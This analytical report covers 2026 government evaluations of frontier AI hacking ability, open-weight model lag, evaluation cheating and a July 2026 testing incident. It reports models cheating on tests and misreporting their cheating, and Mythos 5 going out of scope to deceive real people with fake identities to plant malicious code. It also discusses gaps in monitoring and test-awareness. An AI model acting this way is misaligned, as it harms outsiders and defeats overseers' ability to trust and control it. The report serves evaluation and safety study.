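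The formula's weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is 100 points better than another on puzzles must also be 100 points better at writing exploits. CAISI's own figures for two American models do not fit this well. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the puzzles and Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, but on ExploitBench they scored 40.7% and 38.1%. If all the tasks within each benchmark were equally hard, GPT-5.5's lead would be worth about 160 points on puzzles and 20 on exploits. A combined score falls between the two, so it understates the lead on puzzles and overstates it on exploits.

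### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

On 1 May CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI based this estimate on five equally weighted domains, from mathematics to software engineering. Hacking made up only a fifth of the score, so the 8-month gap is not an estimate of hacking ability. V4 Pro's combined score was 800, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high.

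DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI had mostly used different benchmarks. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's suite, V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5. The gap came mainly from elsewhere:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
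| Software engineering (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |

There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate to DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so their answers were less likely to be in the training data. But Epoch AI, which also measures general ability and does not sell models, found that the leading open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed by an average of four months on its own index, about half of CAISI's estimate.

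CAISI calculated a separate hacking score for GLM-5.2. The model's overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, which puts it six months behind, but its hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which puts it only four months behind. On CTF-Archive-Diamond alone, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 46% in May. With 285 puzzles, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

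### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July, Britain's AISI published its own estimate that recent open-weight models trailed leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 6-to-10-month figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in full.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tasks | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
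|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | All domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking puzzles | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking puzzles | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
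| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons for hacking, put the lag of open models at about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported.

GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on puzzles, but only an older one, from November, on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. There it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. Its good puzzle scores suggest that it stalled because it struggled with long plans, which the puzzles don't require, rather than because it lacked hacking skill, but AISI could not determine the cause.

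DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the range than AISI's summary suggests. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not a leader in hacking even when new. V4 Pro therefore lagged the leaders by more than seven months, though how much more is unknown. The estimated lag of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but fits V4 Pro only on puzzles.

The shorter lag gave defenders less time than in 2025, but open models may have been no closer to closed ones in ability, because closed models were also improving faster. When AISI's time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, a six-month lag meant that the best closed model could do hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best open model could. Over the year to mid-2026, the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days under the same token limit. At that pace, a four-month lag means tasks 2.5 to 3.5 times as long.

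AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If they did, with the same lag, an equivalent open model would appear between August and November. In December, after testing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

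### What ExploitBench measures

The agencies' comparison of Kimi K3 with American models relies heavily on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws that Lee and Brumley describe in *ExploitBench* (2026). For each flaw, the model receives a description and the official fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark therefore does not test whether the model could have found the flaw.

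Lee and Brumley divided that work into 16 milestones, ending with full control of the target program. Many earlier benchmarks counted a task as solved once the model made the program crash, which is much easier. ExploitBench gives partial marks, which show where a model stops. A program checks each milestone without a human or an AI judge, which makes it hard to earn marks by falsely claiming success.

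Each attempt is limited to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A cost limit would penalise expensive models, and a time limit would penalise those with slow providers. A turn limit favours models that think more in each turn, because they can use more computing power before reaching the limit.

CAISI's score is the share of available milestones that a model reaches across all 41 flaws. Because partial progress counts, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without taking full control in a single case.

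### The Kimi K3 assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the exact benchmark scores from the charts.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

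The difference in full control is much too large to be due to chance. The American models took full control in nearly half of the cases. Even a model that could do so in only 7% of such cases would succeed at least once in 41 cases about 95% of the time.

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The model can therefore finish the range, but its true completion rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 40%. Its other nine attempts reached about step 15 on average.

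The unnamed American models behind the averages must have been stronger than those in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, where Mythos Preview had the best ExploitBench score, 57.2%. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 second on AISI's July chart of The Last Ones, so those two are likely candidates.

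Kimi K3 looks much closer to slightly older closed models. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, about 6 points below Opus 4.8 and 8 or 9 below GPT-5.5, which dates from April. This comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by 3 points between the two publications. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, between Opus 4.6 from February (16) and Mythos Preview from April (22), which would put it three to five months behind on that range. The agencies did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, but a lag that short is compatible with their phrase "significantly below", because the best closed models had improved so much since the spring.

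### A hacking score from one benchmark

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its combined hacking scale, but the model's score has a wider uncertainty interval than any other model's because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Other models' scores draw on more tasks in more areas.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every task counts as one pass or fail, all are equally hard, and a model passes 32% of them. With 41 tasks, the 95% interval would extend about 115 points either side of the score. If the model had also attempted the 285 puzzles and passed a similar share, the interval would shrink to about 40 points either side. On CAISI's general scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points above V4 Pro, which CAISI put 8 months behind, so the frontier was gaining nearly 60 points a month. If the hacking scale rose at a similar pace, 115 points either way would equal about two months of progress.

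The interval does not account for untested skills. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on ExploitBench but very differently on puzzles, so testing Kimi K3 on puzzles could have raised or lowered its overall position considerably.

The Decoder offered a possible reason why Kimi K3 scored poorly on hacking but well on general ability. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little hacking skill to copy. The agencies did not examine how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, and the company may have just put less effort into hacking. Not all Chinese models have this weakness, as CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

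### Which safeguards were off

In both the GLM-5.2 report and the joint assessment, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off. This is the right setting for estimating how much time there is to prepare, because it shows the skills that closed models already have and open models may later gain.

The agencies' tests are a poor guide to how much help an attacker can get today, because the public cannot use the versions of the American models that were tested. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and use all of its ability. The practical gap between an open-weight model and the public version of a closed one may therefore be smaller than the published gap, and on some tasks the open model may be more useful. AISI had got past the safeguards of every system in its trends report, so safeguards would restrict a skilled attacker less than a novice. None of the agencies' estimates of the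 gap in months accounts for the effect of safeguards.

CAISI tested public versions separately. On ten ExploitBench tasks, it counted how many messages a model completed before its safeguards stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused on these tasks, but it refused most of a set of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Its safeguards evidently respond more to the stated purpose than to the work requested, and much of the work in an attack looks the same as legitimate security testing. The safety non-profit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

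Refusals also had little effect on AISI's scores for open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a puzzle, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI described the testing as largely unimpeded.

### Tuning and cost

AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tried to adapt its setup to them. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scaffold changes alone had earlier improved a leading model's hacking scores in AISI's tests. Anyone with a model's parameters can also train it on hacking tasks. Testing a model as released therefore gives a lower bound on what a determined group could get from it, and open models may lag behind closed ones by less than the tests measured.

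The open-weight and closed models differ far more in price than in skill. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On puzzles that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per puzzle, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

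V4 Pro looks like much less of a bargain in CAISI's comparison than in AISI's. Depending on the benchmark, it cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that cost much more per token. CAISI's comparison suits a buyer looking for the cheapest model of a given general ability. AISI's is more relevant to hacking because it pairs models that did equally well on hacking puzzles.

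A low price lets an attacker try more often. An attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times for the $85 that one Opus run costs. If the runs were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 51%. But if the model cannot do one of the steps, none of the 71 runs will succeed. Cheap attempts help most with a model like Kimi K3, which can finish the range but rarely does. However, the agencies did not publish what its runs cost.

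### How officials used the Kimi K3 result

On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's release, White House technology adviser David Sacks called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had topped a coding leaderboard. He warned that the United States could lose the AI race and argued for a hands-off approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

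Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the joint assessment as evidence of an American lead. He had done the same with CAISI's DeepSeek report in 2025, when he wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind" (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*). Sacks backed him and wrote that the panic over Kimi should stop, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks added that the American lead was even larger counting models that laboratories had not yet released, and that President Trump's light regulation was working.

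The assessment supports the claim that the best American models were ahead, at least in hacking. Apart from a note on safeguards, it does not cover other abilities. It also has no results for unreleased models, so Sacks's remark about the laboratories needs other evidence. A hacking test also cannot show that a regulatory policy is working. Sacks had drawn the same conclusion about regulation a week earlier, when he thought Kimi K3 was alarmingly strong.

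Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. That is fair if the worry is which country has the strongest model, but for misuse, the American lead matters less than what Kimi K3 can do. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. AISI had said much the same in April about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then giving only to selected organisations. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's parameters for anyone to download, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

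Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the assessment on 13 August. Khanna (2026) accurately quoted its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks, and asked what the department would do about it. But the agencies had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the same tests, so the assessment cannot show whether Kimi K3's safeguards were weaker. Khanna also asked how the department would prevent incidents with future Chinese releases. CAISI can measure a downloadable model soon after it appears, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then people have already downloaded copies.

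## Shortcuts and out-of-scope actions during tests, July to October 2026

The programs that score most of the agencies' tests check only the end result, so a model that copies a flag from a website gets the same score as one that breaks into the system. To find out which happened, testers have to read the transcript, which records the model's commands, their output and any reasoning the model wrote down.

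### Answers copied from the internet

In November 2025 CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in its old transcripts. Its tool used a language model to read each transcript and flag suspicious passages, and staff then confirmed every case of successful cheating. CAISI defines cheating as solving a task by using a gap between what the task should measure and how the testers built it, so that the score no longer measures the intended skill.

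Competitors have posted solutions to many of the 40 Cybench puzzles online. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle using an answer or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's older o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. CAISI also once left a flag in a configuration file by mistake, and models found it there.

Copying had little effect on the Cybench scores. GPT-5's published score was 73.5% on 40 puzzles. If every puzzle had the same number of attempts, that score requires at least five attempts per puzzle, or at least 200 in total. Three copied answers would therefore have added at most 1.5 percentage points, and GPT-5 was 24 points ahead of the next model in CAISI's comparison.

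The problem was more common on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular known flaw in the software on a server. The scoring program checks whether the server ends up in a certain state, such as being offline. Several models caused that state by cruder means than exploiting the flaw. CAISI found this in at least 4.8% of the transcripts, compared with 0.3% for the copied answers on Cybench.

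A distortion of nearly five points can change a ranking. In the 2025 comparison, Opus 4 was about one point ahead of GPT-5 on CVE-Bench. CAISI lists Opus 4, but not GPT-5, among the models that got undeserved credit this way. If the published scores came from the same transcripts, GPT-5 may really have been ahead. The 30-point gap between the American models and DeepSeek's V3.1 is much too large for such a distortion to explain.

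Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. The guesses wasted part of the token budget without inflating the score.

### Correcting a score

Once reviewers have found the false successes, they still have to decide how to count them. Suppose that a program marks a share $s$ of all attempts as solved, and that a share $c$ of all attempts got that mark through a shortcut. Counting those attempts as failures gives a corrected rate of

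$$s-c$$

while leaving them out altogether gives

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

With $s$ at 50% and $c$ at 5%, the corrected rates are 45% and about 47%. With $c$ at 20%, they are 30% and 37.5%. Counting shortcut attempts as failures is right if the model could not have solved the task properly, but too harsh if it could have and found the shortcut first. The choice of correction matters little when shortcuts are rare, but no correction is very convincing when they are common. At worst, cheating invalidates an evaluation entirely. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

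### How often models tried to break the rules

AISI published that analysis on 21 July 2026. It defines cheating more broadly than CAISI does, as any shortcut a model tries, successfully or not, that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The analysis used a language model as an automated monitor to review transcripts of five models on AISI's hacking tests.

All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

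| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They are not comparable with CAISI's 0.3% and 4.8%, which count only successes.

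GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 17.5%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. Repeated runs of the same puzzle tend to have the same outcome, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

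AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. The figures fit that view, since all three OpenAI models tried to cheat at higher rates than both Anthropic models. But five models from two companies are weak evidence for a general rule.

Cheating is an awkward idea in hacking tests because the tester tells the model to break into one system but expects it to leave neighbouring ones alone. Common forms of cheating in AISI's tests included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the test software for the answer. A real intruder has no such limits, so a model that goes out of scope may be showing a skill an attacker would value. Completing the task this way is still a false success, because the score is supposed to measure something else.

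### What transcript review can catch

When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the action was allowed, and may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

Written reasoning is not much better as evidence. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it wrote none in 87% of the cheating cases, according to The Decoder. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action. Reviewers therefore have to examine the model's actions.

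AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of their knowledge, the published results include no successful cheating. This is a good reason to trust results such as the takeovers of The Last Ones, though reviewers cannot rule out shortcuts they did not recognise. Large searches can also miss whole batches of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests wrongly connected to the internet. The company missed one of these cases when it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts.

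In one of AISI's own cases, a setup error made the task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a solution and tried to get into AISI's test infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert. AISI wrote that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. A week after publishing this account, AISI discovered a more serious case.

### The incident of July 2026

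On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, in which seven models had attempted a new cyber range and an existing one. They found 19 out-of-scope actions, spread across 10 runs, that targeted real people and organisations on the live internet.

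| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities to pressure a maintainer, a person who approves changes to the project, but the maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get other people and AI systems to run harmful code. AISI says some of the actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, but it found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to clean up afterwards and tell the people affected.

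AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, as it usually did in its hacking tests, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope of the task, but agents went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions too.

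Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the disabled filters. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had internet access and no filters, and it went out of scope in only 3% of its runs, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.

If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that unlikely about 2% of the time. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone out of scope only because an earlier one had. The clean records of the five other models are also weak evidence that they stay in scope. Those models had about nine runs each on average, and a model that went out of scope in a fifth of its runs would still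 have a 13% chance of nine clean ones.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. On 23 October, AISI published a second investigation, this time into the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given (AISI, 2026). Anthropic published its own assessment the same day.

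For the British investigation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the test in simulation, so that the model could repeat its behaviour without reaching real people. They studied its actions and reasoning, and asked it about the scope of the task. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

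The second finding makes confusion a less convincing explanation. If the model attacked only because it thought the targets weren't real, it should have held back when it could tell that they were. This evidence is limited because a model's answer to a direct question may not match what it assumed in the middle of a long task, and AISI's own July analysis had found that models give unreliable accounts of their behaviour. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from several developers.

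Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware they were being tested.

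The disagreement matters because an improvement that comes from awareness of the test may disappear outside it. Agents can learn a lot about where they are running. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name despite measures to hide it. Newer models also do not always behave better. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

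### Capability and tendency

Breach tests measure capability, while the July incident is evidence about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unprompted. A weak model might try to attack outsiders unasked more often than a very capable one, even if its attempts fail.

AISI's July results suggest that hacking skill can be a poor guide to which model to watch for out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, but Mythos 5 went out of scope much more often in the incident.

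A model's tendency to behave this way also depends heavily on the situation. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 comes from a difficult and partly faulty task with internet access and no filters, and does not apply to an office worker using a public model to write a report. AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was in other settings, and had seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

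The incident is very weak evidence of how often a model would succeed in the real world, even though it avoids the objection that simulated networks are too easy. The agents came across their targets while looking for a way to solve a puzzle, so the targets are not a representative sample of any group, such as small companies or well-defended ones. There is also no clear number of attempts from which to calculate a success rate, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. An agent that thought its targets were simulated may also have worked less carefully than one that knew they were real.

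The failures are not very reassuring. Even four independent failed attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 53%. AISI wrote that in several cases the attack nearly succeeded, its failure depended on people being alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

This one clear incident is enough to show that a frontier model can, without being instructed to, try to deceive real people to achieve an assigned goal. It also involved social engineering, which the British tests of 2024 had left out. Most of Mythos 5's recorded attempts failed, so its skill at social engineering remains unclear.

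### The pause and the new conditions

After the incident AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most testing that week, about two months after the discovery. NCSC had helped with the work. AISI had made three changes that it promised in August:

- Tighter controls on internet access. AISI had earlier said that staff would have to justify granting access, which had been the default. Access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).
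- Live monitoring. In July, general security monitoring had caught the problem only after the fact. The August plan was for a system that could flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.
- Redesigned tests. Designers now have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do. AISI also planned extra checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

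In August, Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and said that detection after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The Australian government's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

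The changes make the tests somewhat less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. Without it, a model has only the tools and information that the testers supply, so a lower score may reflect missing resources rather than a lack of skill. The benefit is that the model cannot look up answers to public puzzles, but this benefit is much smaller on AISI's private ranges because nobody has published their solutions.

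The other changes can affect scores too. If a monitor blocks an action and ends the run, the testers have to decide whether to count the run as a failure or discard it, as they do with shortcuts. Stricter instructions might make a model more cautious even about actions that the rules allow. Checking that every task is solvable should raise scores, because it prevents failures unrelated to the model's ability.

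A reader cannot tell from the scores alone which of these effects is largest. If a model tested in the autumn averages a few steps more or fewer on The Last Ones than Mythos Preview did in the spring, the new conditions could account for the difference. Only results for the same checkpoint under the old and new conditions would separate the effect of the conditions from a difference in capability. Comparisons between models tested under the same rules are safer, including in AISI's December tests on hardened networks. A complete takeover without internet access is stronger evidence of a model's own skill than one with it, because the model had less outside help.

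Earlier results may still change. In August, AISI said it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and arranging for METR to review the incident independently.

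## Hardened networks with no planted route, December 2026

When Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in April, it followed a route that the designers had planted in the network. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the range in every run they completed.

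### How AISI built the network

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that NCSC reviewed the design.

The network has separate sections for general business, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's defences: single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. The design process included threat modelling (working out how an attacker might approach a system) and a security review by experts.

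AISI tested whether a model could find and exploit a route through such a network by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It gave the models a goal and administrative control of the research section, but no further guidance.

A failure is harder to interpret when testers have not planted a route. The testers knew that The Last Ones could be completed, but nobody could be sure of that for Zero Energy until a model succeeded. If every model had failed, the models might have been too weak, or the network might have had no usable route. Once one model succeeded, it was clear that a route existed and that the other models had not found it.

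In this respect the test is also closer to a real intrusion than the earlier ones were. But a model that suspects it is being tested may assume that a solution exists and keep going where a human attacker would move on to an easier target.

### The results

| Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
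| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would lower the interval to 65–99%, still a high success rate.

The intervals use the same Wilson method as the earlier ones for The Last Ones. When every attempt succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to

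$$\frac{n}{n+z^2}$$

With 12 runs and $z = 1.96$, the lower limit is 12/15.84, or about 76%. A model with a perfect score could therefore still fail almost one run in four in the long term. Raising the lower limit to 95% would take 73 successes in a row and cost about $12,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price.

AISI tried GPT-6.2 Astra on only one network of this difficulty, so the results can't show what share of hardened networks it could take over. As with the eight expert puzzles, the larger uncertainty is how the models would do on other targets, and more runs on the same target would not reduce it.

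GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, is the older model. If it also made 12 attempts, two equally good models would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a result this lopsided. In April, by contrast, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times and Opus 4.6 never did, a difference that chance alone could explain. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failure applies only to this setup.

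A jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates how much the models' underlying skill improved, because a single step that a model cannot do can stop every run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows more gradual improvement. The security company tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

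| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

On most of these tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, a big improvement but not a jump from incapable to near-perfect. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy does not mean it can solve every hacking problem.

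### Five hours against five months

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. AISI had spent five months building the range, which some news coverage treated as the human equivalent of the model's run. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building the test with solving it. The builders had to install and secure every system in the network, while an attacker needs only one way through. A fair comparison would use the time skilled human attackers need on the same network.

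The five-hour figure is also the best of 12 runs. The median time was 15.4 hours, nearly three times as long, and the median cost was more than three times as high. Elapsed time depends partly on how fast the provider's computers run the model, so it measures skill less reliably than the success rate does.

The five months do matter for the testers, because AISI had meant the range to stay difficult for some time and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, in a post that Constantin quotes. With both Astra models at 100%, success rates on Zero Energy no longer separate the strongest models. Speed and price still do, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was about 2.8 times as fast and 2.6 times as cheap as GPT-6 Astra's.

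A bigger token budget does not explain the progress since April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, and in the spring AISI had allowed 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones. At least half of the successful runs would have fitted within that limit, on a network that AISI considers significantly harder, though it cannot say precisely by how much.

### Original research by the models

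According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, the two Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, in addition to applying known techniques. AISI was struck by this behaviour, which it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

That comparison needs some care, because models had less need to do original research on the earlier ranges. The Last Ones contains mostly familiar kinds of weakness, which a model can exploit with standard methods once it recognises them, so a model capable of original research might never have shown that ability there. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is better evidence that the ability is new, or at least much stronger, because it faced the same network and had the same need for original research.

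The finding is relevant to the dispute over Mythos Preview, whose critics had accepted that it could follow a chain of known weaknesses but doubted that it could do much more. On Zero Energy, the two later models had to work out the chain themselves.

### How the range differed from a real company

Because of a configuration error, the models could reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI had planned. They had no passwords, but AISI considers the extra access equivalent to assumed compromise, Thesis9 reports. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could break in from the internet, but much better evidence of what they could do after an intruder had got in some other way, such as with a stolen password.

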